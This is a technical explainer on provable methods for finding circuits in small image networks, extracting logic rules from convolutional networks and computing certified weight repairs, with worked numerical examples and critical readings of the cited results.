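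There can be more than one minimal circuit. In the example with four filters, a greedy search that tests b first ends with {a, c}, and one that tests c first ends with {a, b}. Both are as small as possible. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes a checklist for claims about minimal circuits, which includes whether researchers have tried different ways of breaking such ties. Hadad and colleagues used one fixed order, from the last layer to the first. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that Hadad and colleagues' method certifies a circuit's behaviour without showing that it is the network's one true circuit.

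### Digits, photographs, road signs and runways

Hadad and colleagues tested the method on four small networks:

- An MNIST network with 34 neurons, which recognises handwritten digits. (The paper also gives 31, but its layers of 13, 11 and 10 neurons add up to 34.)
- A CIFAR-10 network with 72 filters, which sorts small photographs into ten classes.
- A GTSRB network with 48 filters, which recognises 43 kinds of German road sign.
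- A TaxiNet network with 8 filters, which predicts a steering value for a taxiing aircraft from pictures of a runway.

Each search ran on at least 100 batches of three images. The comparison method used the same greedy search but checked only the three images themselves. The table shows averages for input robustness.

| Network | ε | Size, sampled | Provably robust, sampled | Time, sampled | Size, proved | Time, proved |
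|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 0.010 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 15.8 | 612 s |
| GTSRB | 0.001 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 29.6 | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 0.005 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 6.8 | 180 s |

All the proved circuits were robust by design, because the search removes a component only when the verifier proves that the circuit stays robust without it. The informative results are that, on every network, more than half of the sampled circuits failed, and that fixing this took only one to three more components on average.

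On MNIST, the proved circuits mostly contained the sampled ones. At ε = 0.01, proved circuits had on average about four neurons that their sampled counterparts lacked, and were missing fewer than one that the counterparts had. Sampling therefore found useful components but missed others that matter for nearby inputs.

The comparison favours the proofs somewhat, because the sampled search wasn't designed to find robust circuits. It would take less computation to run the same search on deliberately altered images as well, then use the verifier once, on the final circuit. Hadad and colleagues also write that even infinitesimal changes break the sampled circuits, which can't generally be true. A ReLU network's output changes continuously, so a circuit that is well within the tolerance on one image stays within it for small enough changes. On CIFAR-10, the share of sampled circuits that were robust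 rose from 46.5 to 73.7 per cent when ε fell from 0.015 to 0.007.

As the region grows, proved circuits soon need most of the network. At ε = 0.05, proved MNIST circuits needed an average of 28.8 of the 34 neurons, and no sampled circuit was robust. At ε = 0.01, TaxiNet circuits needed an average of 7.9 of the 8 filters.

For the three classifiers, the proof guarantees only that the correct class's score changes by at most 2 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and at most 5 on GTSRB. In a standard classifier, raising one score by 2 multiplies that class's odds against any other class by about 7, and raising it by 5 multiplies them by about 150. The proof does not limit changes in the other classes' scores, so the circuit and the network may choose different labels.

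How fragile sampled circuits appear depends heavily on the criterion. In a further MNIST test, Hadad and colleagues required the right digit to keep at least half of its original lead over the runner-up. Sampled circuits then had 5.2 neurons and 73 per cent of them were robust, while proved circuits had 12.0 neurons. When the researchers instead required all ten scores to stay within 4, sampled circuits had 25.6 neurons and only 6 per cent of them were robust, while proved circuits had 28.1 neurons.

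For patching robustness, they compared circuits found with zeros, with average values and with proofs.

| Network | Zeros: size, robust | Averages: size, robust | Proved: size | Time, proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 65.1, 46.4% | 64.1, 33.3% | 65.6 | 5,409 s |
| MNIST | 20.0, 58.0% | 19.2, 55.7% | 17.0 | 715 s |
| GTSRB | 32.6, 38.0% | 33.4, 40.5% | 34.3 | 2,907 s |
| TaxiNet | 5.8, 57.1% | 5.4, 63.3% | 5.4 | 176 s |

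The CIFAR-10 circuits contain about 90 per cent of the network's filters, so a person has almost as much to read as in the full network. The circuits are this large partly because the tolerance was only 0.1. The percentages for that network are uncertain because they exclude the 31 per cent of cases in which the verifier timed out on a circuit found with zeros or averages. Depending on how those cases turned out, the true percentage for circuits found with zeros could be between about 32 and 63.

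On MNIST, the proved circuits were smaller than the others, but their size grew with ε, from an average of 11.3 neurons at ε = 0.005 to 23.2 at ε = 0.05. A smaller ε keeps the patched values closer to the normal ones, so the circuit itself has less to compute.

### How far this is from an ImageNet classifier

The proved search on CIFAR-10 took about 50 minutes, or 41 seconds per filter. ResNet-50 has 22,720 filters, so at the same speed one circuit would take about 11 days. But each query would be far harder, because an ImageNet network usually takes in about 150,000 numbers per image, compared with 3,072 for CIFAR-10, and ResNet-50 has about 50 layers with weights, compared with seven on the main path of the CIFAR-10 network. The encoding also adds a second copy of much of the network, or more for the combined check.

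Hadad and colleagues report that current verifiers can handle some networks with a million parameters, while ResNet-50 has about 25 million. They expect their method to improve as verifiers do. In August 2026, *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* still described proof-based circuit methods as limited to small models.

### Why finding the smallest circuit is hard

Even with faster verifiers, choosing among all the possible circuits would still be difficult. A network with 72 filters has 2⁷² subsets of filters, more than 10²¹. Adolfi and colleagues examined whether a method could avoid searching through them. They studied multilayer perceptrons at the level of individual neurons and proved how hard various questions about circuits are to answer in the worst case.

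Deciding whether a network contains a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the network on one input is NP-complete. Running a proposed circuit is a quick way to check it, but no known method always finds one quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. Restricting the problem to shallow networks with small weights, or to small circuits, doesn't remove the difficulty in general. Unless widely held assumptions in complexity theory are wrong, no fast method can guarantee a circuit close to the smallest size.

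If the circuit must agree with the network on every possible input, the problem moves into a harder complexity class, Σ₂ᵖ. Even checking a proposed circuit is then difficult, because it requires ruling out a disagreement on every input. Hadad and colleagues' regions fall between these cases, since each contains infinitely many images but is a small part of the input space. Checking a circuit over such a region is already NP-hard.

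ACDC removes one connection at a time and runs in a reasonable time so, given these results, it is unlikely to solve the hard problems in general. Adolfi and colleagues argue that it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which may contain many unnecessary parts. They also suggest that the gap between the one-input and all-input problems partly explains why circuits that pass tests on a dataset often fail outside it.

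Worst-case results don't show that any particular trained network is hard to analyse. Training could produce structure that makes circuits easy to find, although Adolfi and colleagues think the experiments so far suggest otherwise. They also point out that the one-input problem can be translated into logical satisfiability, for which good solvers exist. Hadad and colleagues similarly pass their blocking sets to such a solver.

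Some useful questions can still be answered. For example, an engineer who suspects ten neurons may want to know whether removing any combination of them changes the answer on one image. The engineer has to test only 1,024 combinations, however large the network is. This would reveal backup neurons, which can make a repair fail.

### Using a proved circuit to trace an error

The proofs in this section compare a circuit with its network without using the correct answer. If the network classifies a cat as a car, a circuit that provably agrees with it does too, and the proof does not reveal the error.

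Even this shared error is guaranteed only if the proof keeps the circuit's scores close enough to the network's. Suppose the network scores a picture of a cat 6 for "car" and 5 for "cat". If every circuit score is within 0.4 of the network's, the circuit scores "car" at least 5.6 and "cat" at most 5.4, so it must repeat the mistake. If the proof only keeps the correct class's score within 2, as in the main experiments, the circuit could score "cat" 7 and "car" 3, and the cause of the error might lie outside the circuit.

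A proved circuit could still narrow the search for a cause. A researcher could start from mislabelled photographs and require that the wrong label stay ahead of the right one throughout a small region around each photograph. With other components set to zero, the circuit would provably reproduce the network's errors within those regions, whereas the circuits that Zhang and colleagues tested often failed to reproduce the network's mistakes. If the circuit were as small as the average input-robust circuit on CIFAR-10, the researcher would have 19 of 72 filters to examine.

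The blocking sets would be even more useful for repair. Under this criterion, a blocking set is a group of filters whose removal makes the wrong label lose its lead at one or more points in the region. Listing all blocking sets of up to three filters would give a set of candidate edits. Each edit would need further tests, because it might produce another wrong label, change the label on only part of the region, or harm other images. The 53 filters outside the circuit might also contribute to the error, since the network could contain a second circuit that produces it.

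Hadad and colleagues did not use their proved circuits to trace a network's mistakes. They built the circuits only from images that the classifiers labelled correctly and from runway pictures with small prediction errors. It is unclear whether anyone else has tried.

The closest the researchers come to diagnosing failures is examining why sampled circuits fail. For a CIFAR-10 photograph of a bird, they found a small change to the image that the proved circuit could withstand. Much of the change lay below the bird. The two circuits shared three first-layer filters, which gave negative or weak outputs in that area. The proved circuit had a fourth filter that responded strongly there, and the researchers suggest that it may stabilise the signal. For an image of a roundabout sign, heatmaps of the important areas matched the network's better for a proved circuit with 26 filters than for a sampled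 circuit with 35. Both examples are single images chosen as illustrations, and they concern a circuit's errors on images that the network got right.

Other proofs compare a model's outputs with the correct answers. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues used their understanding of a small transformer to prove a minimum accuracy for it. The transformer's task was to find the largest of several numbers, so correctness was simple to define. A low bound wouldn't identify the faulty component.

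*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) compares a circuit with a reference program that specifies the right decision. A solver either proves that the two agree on every input in a stated set or returns a counterexample to investigate. At the scale of GPT-2, the researchers verified a three-connection circuit for closing quotation marks on 1,280 prompts. They had failed to find a suitable circuit in the trained model, so they removed its normalisation steps and replaced some of its attention heads with short programs. The proof therefore applies to the rebuilt model, not the original.

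## Rules extracted from a network and used to correct it

A program can check a short list of if-then rules far more easily than a full-size network, so researchers have tried to translate networks into rules. The translation can be exact for the monotonic graph networks described earlier, but it is only approximate for an ordinary convolutional network. People can still read the approximate rules, object to one and retrain the network accordingly.

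### Turning filters into rules

Padalkar, Wang and Gupta (2024), in *NeSyFOLD*, extract rules from the filters in a network's last convolutional layer. Padalkar, Ślusarz and colleagues (2024), in *A Neurosymbolic Framework for Bias Correction in Convolutional Neural Networks*, describe this extraction step by step and build a correction method on it. The extraction works as follows:

1. The network runs on every training image. For each filter, a program squares all the values in the output map, adds them up and takes the square root. This gives the filter one score per image.
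2. The program compares the score with the filter's threshold, θ = α × mean + γ × standard deviation, where the mean and standard deviation cover all training images and α and γ are settings. A score above the threshold becomes 1 (active), and any other score becomes 0.
3. A rule-learning algorithm called FOLD-SE-M receives the resulting table, with a row for each image and a column for each filter, and learns rules for each class.
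4. The program names each filter in the rules after the objects it responds to.

Suppose a filter scores 2, 2, 6 and 6 on four images. The mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 2, so with α = 1 and γ = 0.5 the threshold is 5, and the filter counts as active on the last two images. A score of 50 would also count as active, and a score of 4.9 as inactive.

Sawant and Krejčí give an example of a rule, which one can write in the notation of logic programs as

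kitchen(X) :- 54(X), not 3(X)

The rule means that image X shows a kitchen if filter 54 is active and filter 3 is not. The first condition is a default, which FOLD-SE-M looks for first, and the second is an exception to it. Suppose filter 54 is active on 40 kitchens and 6 bathrooms. If six errors for 40 correct cases is within a set limit, the algorithm accepts "kitchen if 54". It then swaps the roles of the two groups and looks for a condition that picks out the six bathrooms. If filter 3 is active on all six and on none of the kitchens, "not 3" becomes the exception. Another setting controls the minimum number of training images a rule must cover, which prevents the algorithm from creating a separate rule for every unusual photograph.

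To name filter 54, the program takes the training images that activate the filter most and marks the areas where the filter responds. It compares these areas with outlines of the objects in each image, drawn by people or by another model. The score for an object is the area shared by the response and the object, divided by the total area the two cover. If the filter responds in 50 squares of a grid, a worktop covers 60 and they share 40, the score is 40/70, or about 0.57. The program combines the scores over several images and names the filter after the best-matching object or objects, so 54(X) might become worktop1(X).

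### How closely the rules match the network

Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi (2020) had already shown in *ERIC* that a logic program could approximate a convolutional network. They set each filter's threshold at its average, learned the rules with a decision tree and named the filters by looking at images. They trained VGG16, a standard image classifier, on three kinds of road scene at a time from Places, a large collection of photographs of locations.

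The network labelled 94.7 per cent of test images of desert roads, forest roads and streets correctly, and the rules labelled 90.3 per cent correctly. The 25 rules used only 33 of the layer's 512 filters. With driveways in place of desert roads, the network reached 90.9 per cent but the rules only 69.6 per cent. Over all ten combinations, the rules were on average about 10 percentage points less accurate than the network. When Townsend and colleagues extracted rules from several layers at once, accuracy fell as they added layers and the program grew exponentially.

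For desert roads, forest roads and highways, the two accuracies were almost equal, at 81.5 and 81.4 per cent. But two systems that each misclassify about 18.5 per cent of images could still disagree on up to 37 per cent of them. Rule fidelity measures their agreement directly. On six small sets of Places scenes, NeSyFOLD's rules averaged 89 per cent accuracy and 90 per cent fidelity, with 29 conditions per rule set.

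The main goal of later work was to make the rule sets smaller. Padalkar and colleagues report that training filters to respond more selectively shrinks the rule sets considerably without reducing accuracy or fidelity. NeSyFOLD-G, the method in *Using Logic Programming and Kernel Grouping for Improving Interpretability* (2024), groups filters with similar output maps before applying a threshold.

Townsend and colleagues also used their rules to explain three mistakes that both the network and the rules made. Under one rule, a scene is a desert road if a grass filter is active and three tree filters are not. One photograph of a forest road had grass beside the road and perhaps too few trees to activate the tree filters, and both systems labelled it a desert road. This diagnosis is easy to follow, but testing it would require activating the tree filters artificially to see whether the network's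 label changes.

### Retraining a network to ignore the sky

NeSyBiCor, the correction method from 2024, starts with a person reading the rules and then writing constraints that list unwanted and wanted concepts for each class. In a network that distinguishes desert roads from streets, one rule identified desert roads by the sky. For desert roads, Padalkar and colleagues listed sky and building as unwanted, and ground, sand and desert as wanted.

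The network has no component called "sky", so the program has to translate the word into numbers. It takes the filters with "sky" in their names that count in favour of a desert road. For each one, it averages the output maps for the ten training images that activate it most, then it averages the results over the filters. This gives a list of numbers, or vector, for sky. Retraining adds the following penalty to the ordinary training loss:

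penalty = Σ_images Σ_filters [λ_B Σ_b cos(r, b) − λ_G Σ_g cos(r, g)]

Here r is a filter's output map on one image, written as a list. Each b is an unwanted vector, and each g is a wanted one. Cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists with the same proportions and 0 for lists that don't overlap. The researchers set λ_B to 0.05 and λ_G to 0.001, which gave avoiding unwanted concepts 50 times the weight of learning wanted ones.

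Suppose each output map has two rows and two columns. The sky vector is (1, 1, 0, 0), since the sky filters respond in the top row, and the ground vector is (0, 0, 1, 1). A filter with output (3, 3, 4, 4) has a similarity of 0.6 to the sky vector and 0.8 to the ground vector, so it adds 0.05 × 0.6 − 0.001 × 0.8 = 0.0292 to the penalty. If retraining stops the filter from responding in the top row, its output becomes (0, 0, 4, 4) and its contribution drops to −0.001.

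These vectors describe only where in the picture a filter responds, so a treetop filter with output (2, 2, 0, 0) would get the full penalty for sky. The formula also does not depend on the image's class. In a network that classifies desert roads, forest roads and streets, buildings are unwanted for both kinds of road but wanted for streets, so the two parts of the penalty could push the same filter in opposite directions.

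New sky filters can appear during retraining, such as ones that respond to dense clouds instead of clear blue sky, so the program extracts the rules again every five epochs and averages the new vectors with the old ones.

### Results on Places

Padalkar and colleagues tested NeSyBiCor on VGG16 networks trained on two or three kinds of scene, with 4,000 training and 1,000 test photographs of each kind. The table compares the rules before and after 50 epochs of retraining. The "unwanted" column gives the share of rule-classified training images whose classification involved an unwanted concept.

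| Scenes | Unwanted | Rule accuracy | Rule fidelity | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bathroom, bedroom, kitchen | 66% to 47% | 86% to 78% | 87% to 74% | 41 to 11 |
| Desert road, forest road, street | 36% to 1% | 91% to 93% | 93% to 86% | 23 to 9 |
| Desert road, driveway, highway | 67% to 29% | 79% to 74% | 82% to 78% | 51 to 24 |
| Bathroom, bedroom | 11% to 0% | 92% to 93% | 92% to 88% | 23 to 6 |
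| Desert road, street | 46% to 0% | 97% to 97% | 97% to 96% | 10 to 4 |
| Desert road, highway | 46% to 36% | 86% to 86% | 91% to 77% | 27 to 6 |

On average, the use of unwanted concepts fell from 45 to 19 per cent, while rule accuracy fell only from 89 to 87 per cent. In three of the six sets, the unwanted concepts almost or entirely disappeared from the rules' decisions, but in the other three they still played a part in 29 to 47 per cent of cases. Wanted concepts didn't always replace them. For desert roads and highways, the share of images classified using a wanted concept and no unwanted one fell from 47 to 29 per cent.

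All these figures describe the rules and leave out the retrained network's accuracy, so we don't know how far that fell, if at all. Fidelity fell in every set, so the rules are a worse guide to the network than before. For desert roads and highways, the rules are right on 86 per cent of test images and the network agrees with them on 77 per cent. The network's own accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 63 to 91 per cent.

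Padalkar and colleagues suggest that a loss of accuracy on these photographs could mean a gain on photographs from other sources. Such a gain is the main reason to remove a misleading cue, but they tested the rules only on more images from Places. In the journal version, Padalkar, Ślusarz and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that thresholding severely reduces the rules' accuracy as the number of classes grows. They also warn against banning a concept the network needs, because a network that can't use beds, for example, may have no other good way to recognise a bedroom.

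### Feedback rules about concepts

Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2021), in *Right for the Right Concept*, let a person correct a model with a rule such as "never use grey". Their model has two parts. One converts a picture into a table of objects, with entries for properties such as size, shape, colour and material, and the other predicts the class from that table. They use integrated gradients, the method used in the CoinRun study, to measure how much each entry contributed to a prediction. They then turn the rule into a penalty on any contribution from the colour grey.

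They tested the model on CLEVR-Hans3, a set of computer-generated pictures of simple objects, with the pictures divided into three classes. Pictures in the first class contain a large cube and a large cylinder. The cube is grey in every training picture but has a random colour in the test pictures, so a model that relies on grey will fail the test. The grey rule raised test accuracy on this class from 53.0 to 83.5 per cent.

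Accuracy over all three classes rose only from 81.7 to 83.3 per cent, which Stammer and colleagues call a minor advantage. Because the classes are equally large, average accuracy on the other two must have fallen from about 96 to 83 per cent. That drop looks considerable, though the results varied a lot between runs. When the researchers gave the model the full class rules as feedback instead, overall accuracy rose to 91.3 per cent.

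They also tried to correct an ordinary convolutional network by marking which objects it should attend to. Its test accuracy barely changed, from 70.3 to 70.8 per cent, because a network that attends to the right cube can still use the cube's colour. On a version with seven classes, the same feedback raised accuracy from 84.5 to 89.3 per cent. NeSyBiCor's vectors also record locations, so the method may have a similar weakness with cues such as colour.

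Stammer and colleagues simulated the person's feedback and used it to correct only the part of the model that reasons about the table. They had already trained the other part to recognise objects and their properties, so "grey" referred to a specific entry in the table. VGG16 has no such entry, and a filter named "sky" is only a rough substitute.

### A constraint that the rules satisfy and the network violates

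Suppose a network distinguishes desert roads from streets using the scores of a ground filter, g, and a sky filter, s. It answers "desert road" if

g + 2s − 8 > 0

In training, every desert road has g = 6 and s = 3, and every street has g = 2 and s = 1. With equally many of each, α = 1 and γ = 0.5, the thresholds are 5 for ground and 2.5 for sky. Both filters are then active on all desert roads and inactive on all streets. Either one is enough to separate the classes, so the rule learner may use only the ground filter:

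desert_road(X) :- ground(X)

This rule satisfies the constraint "never use sky". It also agrees with the network on every training image, since the network computes 4 for desert roads and −4 for streets. But the network still uses the sky. For a street under a wide sky, with g = 2 and s = 4, it computes 2 + 8 − 8 = 2 and answers "desert road", while the rule gives "street". A program could prove that the sky filter never affects the rule's answer, but the proof wouldn't apply to the network.

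Similar duplication might partly explain why the rule sets shrink after NeSyBiCor. Padalkar and colleagues take the smaller rule sets as a sign that the filters have learned more targeted concepts. But the rule sets would also shrink if several filters carried the same information, since the rule learner would then need only one of them.

Thresholding can also cause a disagreement by itself. If g = 4.9 and s = 2.4, both filters count as inactive and the rules give "street", while the network computes 1.7 and outputs "desert road".

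The rules also begin at the last convolutional layer. If earlier layers make the ground filter respond partly to a bright sky, the sky can influence even the rules' answer. This may not be clear from the filter's name, because the name is based on the images that activate the filter most and on whichever objects have been outlined. Padalkar and colleagues note that "sand" would have suited one filter better than "ground", but that name wasn't possible with the available outlines. Polysemantic filters make the problem worse, and Townsend and colleagues acknowledge that ERIC assumes one concept per filter.

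Retraining doesn't guarantee that any of these gaps will close. The penalty discourages unwanted responses, but training can still leave them in place if that improves classification, whereas a method that solves for new weights under hard constraints can't return weights that violate those constraints.

Logical rules can also describe how the components of a circuit connect. In *From Circuit Evidence to Mechanistic Theory*, Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026) learn such descriptions from examples using inductive logic programming. They compare the descriptions by θ-subsumption, in which one description covers another if substituting terms for its variables turns all its conditions into conditions of the other. For example, "some component feeds an attention head" covers "MLP 3 feeds attention head 7, which feeds the output". They report that their descriptions separate circuits by structure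 much better than standard graph comparisons do, and transfer between models of different sizes. This could help researchers recognise the same mechanism in two networks, but matching descriptions don't prove what either network will output.

### Right answers from the wrong concepts

A network can satisfy every rule and still attach the wrong meaning to its concepts, a problem that researchers call a reasoning shortcut. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, illustrate it with four outputs, n₀ to n₃, which should stand for the digits 0 to 3. Each digit belongs to exactly one output, and there are two rules:

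- The digits for n₀ and n₃ add up to 3.
- The digits for n₁ and n₂ add up to 3.

The intended order is 0, 1, 2, 3, but 0, 2, 1, 3 also satisfies both rules. The digits form two pairs that add up to 3: 0 with 3, and 1 with 2. Either pair can go to n₀ and n₃, and the digits within each pair can go in either order. That gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 valid assignments, of which seven are shortcuts. A network that has swapped 1 and 2 gets every sum right in training, but gives 6 when it is later used to multiply 1 by 3.

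Fixing n₁ as 1 forces n₂ to be 2, so only n₀ and n₃ can still swap. That leaves two assignments, although Takemura and colleagues give four. Fixing n₀ as 0 as well leaves only the intended one.

Takemura and colleagues show that checking whether any two digits can be swapped is not enough to establish that only one assignment of digits satisfies a rule. Suppose three outputs must count upwards, with 0 following 2. The assignments 0, 1, 2; 1, 2, 0; and 2, 0, 1 all satisfy this rule, although swapping any two digits in any of them breaks it.

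Deciding whether a set of rules allows only the intended assignment is coNP-complete. A program can quickly check whether a proposed alternative, called a shortcut, satisfies the rules, but no known method can always quickly confirm that no shortcut exists. Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, which is at least as hard. Given a list of additional constraints that each fix one or more outputs, finding the smallest subset that removes all the shortcuts is NP-hard.

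On eight test problems, a solver finished searching for shortcuts in about half a second or less. When each concept had to belong to exactly one output, two arithmetic problems had no shortcuts and two had one each. Two driving problems with 21 outputs each had at least 10,000, the search limit. The researchers used only a few artificial examples for the driving problems, so a full training set might rule out many of these shortcuts.

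Takemura and colleagues also tested a repair that fixes one output at a time, this time allowing several outputs to share a concept. It removed all shortcuts in six of the eight problems. In one of the two driving problems, it had to fix 21 outputs, which means specifying every concept by hand, and it failed in the other. A proof that a set of rules has no shortcuts covers only the rules, and a trained network may still break some of them.

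NeSyFOLD is less exposed to swapped labels because it names filters after training, by comparing them with labelled objects. *Logic of Hypotheses* (2025) also names units after training, in a task with three-by-three boards on which handwritten digits stand for X, O and blank. It checks which symbol each of the network's three output units responds to, then names the units and reads the learned formulas. Training can't swap names assigned afterwards, but this approach works only if each unit responds consistently to one thing.

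### Letting the rules decide

The rules' fidelity to the network doesn't matter if the rules make the decision. *NeSyFOLD* replaces all the layers after the last convolutional one with rules, so there is no separate network answer for the rules' output to differ from. A proof about the rules then holds for the model's decision, given the filter outputs. Padalkar, Wang and Gupta explain in a shorter paper that the software that runs the rules can also produce a justification for each prediction, so an engineer can see which conditions led to a wrong label.

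After retraining, the rules for bathrooms, bedrooms and kitchens used seven filters, which can be active or inactive in 128 combinations. A program could check them all and prove, for example, that the answer is never "kitchen" unless a filter for a sink, work surface or range is active, or find a counterexample. It could also check the roughly 17 million combinations of the 24 filters used before retraining. An engineer could delete an unwanted rule and know exactly which combinations would get a different answer, but would still need to measure how many real photographs produce those combinations.

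This approach loses accuracy when it thresholds the filter outputs. In *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters*, Padalkar, Lee and colleagues (2025) address this by pushing the outputs towards two values during training, so that the threshold discards less. They reportedly reduced the accuracy gap between the rules and the original network to about 3 per cent and made the rule sets 53 per cent smaller on average.

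The guarantee still starts from the filter outputs, so it doesn't cover changes to the image. If filter 54 scores 5.1 and its threshold is 5, a slight change to the image could switch it off and change the answer. A verifier could extend the guarantee to the pixels by proving that filter 54 stays above its threshold, and filter 3 below its own, for every image in a small region around the original. The kitchen rule's conditions would then hold for all those images. But the verifier would have to analyze all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, a far larger network than those on which Hadad and colleagues ran their proofs.

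## Weight repairs computed with a proof

A constraint solver can take a rule as a condition on a network's weights and either return weights that meet it or report that it can't. *NNrepair* (Usman, Gopinath and colleagues, 2021) applies this to image classifiers. It first picks out a few suspect weights, then uses a solver to find small changes to them.

### Suspect neurons in NNrepair

NNrepair identifies suspect neurons from activation patterns, which record whether each neuron in a layer is on (above zero) or off. A decision tree learns which patterns go with a correct label. In a layer of two neurons, for example, every correctly labelled image of class 0 might have the first neuron off and the second on. If both neurons are on for a mislabelled image of class 0, the first neuron is the suspect.

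The program then scores each connection into the suspect neuron as the connection's average absolute signal over failing images minus the same average over passing images. The solver can change the weights of only the top-scoring 10 per cent of connections.

In one of the paper's examples, the suspect neuron receives 2.5 through a weight of 2 and 2.75 through a weight of −1.5. The sum is 5 − 4.125 = 0.875, so the neuron is on. The second connection has the higher score. If δ is the change to its weight, turning the neuron off requires

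0.875 + 2.75δ ≤ 0

so δ must be about −0.32 or lower. Correctly labelled images add similar conditions, which keep the neuron in its right state for them. The solver returns −0.4, the weight becomes −1.9, and the image gets the right label.

This localisation rests on correlations. No step ablates the suspect neuron or tests whether it causes the error, so its activity might differ on failing images only as a side effect of something else. The link between pattern and label has also only been observed on the training images. *Prophecy* (2025), a paper on the tool that finds the patterns, describes how a verifier can prove, for some patterns, that every matching input gets the label. Usman and colleagues used unproved patterns, so a solution in an inner layer ensures only that the images in the constraints match the pattern. They usually get the right label too, but this isn't guaranteed.

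In the last layer, the constraints apply directly to the class scores, so a solution ensures the right label for every image given to the solver. But NNrepair solves for each class separately and then combines the results by voting, averaging or applying all the changes together. The combined classifier may violate constraints that the individual solutions satisfied.

Repair worked best on a backdoored MNIST digit classifier, where a white square in the corner of an image made the network output "7". Changing the last layer raised accuracy on images with the square from 10.4 to 55.9 per cent and lowered accuracy on clean images from 98.6 to 95.5 per cent. The same kind of repair on CIFAR-10 photographs raised accuracy only from 15.9 to 19.7 per cent. On ordinary images, no repair improved accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points. These figures slightly overstate the gains, because the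 researchers reported whichever way of combining the solutions did best on the test images.

The inner-layer repair, which uses the patterns to choose suspect neurons, raised accuracy on the MNIST backdoor by 1.8 points, while the last-layer repair raised it by 45.6. The pattern-based diagnosis therefore contributed nothing to the best result. Usman and colleagues state that their method gives no formal guarantee.

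### Separating the switches from the values

Solving for weights is hard because changing a weight in a ReLU network changes both a neuron's slope and the point at which it switches on. For example, a neuron that computes ReLU(x − 1) is off until x exceeds 1. Raising the weight on x from 1 to 2 gives ReLU(2x − 1), which has twice the slope and switches on earlier, at x = 0.5. With many neurons, a solver has to consider a huge number of on-off combinations, and repairing even one layer exactly is NP-hard.

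Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, get around this with a decoupled network, which runs two copies of the original. The activation copy keeps the original weights and only determines which neurons are on. The value copy computes the output, with each neuron on or off according to the activation copy. Before the repair, the two copies have the same weights, so the output matches the original network's. A repair changes only the value copy. In the example, the neuron still switches on at x = 1, and above that point its value is 2x − 1.

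With the switches fixed for a given input x, changing the weights of one layer has a linear effect:

N′(x) = N(x) + J_x Δ

Here Δ lists the changes to the layer's weights, and J_x gives the change in each output per unit change in each weight. The formula is exact for changes of any size in a decoupled network, whereas in an ordinary network it is an approximation for small changes. It would fail if two layers changed at once, because their changes would multiply.

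For an image to get the label "cat", its "cat" score must be higher than every other score, which is a set of linear inequalities. Finding the smallest Δ that satisfies them is a linear program, which solvers handle efficiently. An earlier exact method by Goldberger and colleagues, which kept the ordinary network, repaired only three points of an aircraft network after running for days.

After decoupling, the repaired model is no longer an ordinary network, and its output can jump. In the example, the neuron's value goes from 0 to 1 as soon as x passes 1, whereas the output of an ordinary ReLU network always changes continuously. A tiny change to an image could therefore change the output suddenly. These jumps can't happen if the repair changes only a linear output layer, since no switches come after it, and the repaired model can then also run as an ordinary network.

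### Why checking the corners is enough

For a finite list of images, the linear program includes every image, so its solution is already a proof. To cover infinitely many inputs, Sotoudeh and Thakur use linear regions. These are the parts of the input space within which every neuron stays either on or off, so that the network's output is a linear function of the input. Consider a network with two ReLUs:

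y = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1)

The network outputs y = 0 for x below 0, y = x for x between 0 and 1, and y = 2 − x for x above 1. Suppose the specification requires y to be at least 0.5 for every x from 1 to 2. The network violates it above x = 1.5, and at x = 2 its output is 0.

The interval from 1 to 2 lies within one linear region, so checking its two ends is enough. Every point between them is a weighted average of the ends, and its output is the same weighted average of their outputs. For instance, 1.2 is 0.8 times 1 plus 0.2 times 2, so its output is 0.8 times the output at 1 plus 0.2 times the output at 2. If the outputs at both ends are at least 0.5, so is every output between them. The same argument holds in more dimensions, where a region has more corners.

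The check must include the corners of every region that the specification touches. If the specification were that y must be at most 0.8 for x from 0 to 2, the original network would pass at both ends, where y is 0, but fail at x = 1, where two regions meet and y is 1. Since the repair does not change the activation copy, the regions stay the same, and corners computed before the repair remain correct afterwards. The program checks a corner shared by two regions once for each region, because the repaired output may jump there.

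### The smallest repair and the most local repair

Let a be the change to the first output weight in the example and b the change to the second. The specification requires 1 + a ≥ 0.5 at x = 1 and 2a + b ≥ 0.5 at x = 2. Because a is doubled at x = 2, the repair with the smallest total change adds 0.25 to the first weight and leaves the second unchanged.

| Repair | Total change | y at 0.5 | y at 1 | y at 2 | y at 3 |
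|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Add 0.25 to the first weight | 0.25 | 0.625 | 1.25 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| Add 0.5 to the second weight | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The smallest repair raises y by 25 per cent for every x between 0 and 1, where nothing was wrong. Adding 0.5 to the second weight is twice as large a change but doesn't affect y in that interval. But above x = 2, the second repair changes the output more than the first does, so which one is more local depends on which inputs matter. If "smallest" means the smallest maximum change to any weight, the smallest repair instead adds 1/6 to both weights.

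Sotoudeh and Thakur's proof therefore shows that the weight change is minimal, but it doesn't limit how much the network's behaviour changes. They expect small weight changes to preserve existing behaviour, which is reasonable but not proved. An engineer can protect the network's behaviour on certain inputs by adding them to the specification. If the example also required y to stay at 1 when x = 1, a would have to be 0 and the solver would return the second repair. Sotoudeh and Thakur similarly included some correctly handled inputs in their specifications.

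### What "no repair exists" means

If the inequalities contradict each other, the solver can prove that no solution exists. Gradient descent can't do this, since a failed training run might have succeeded with other settings.

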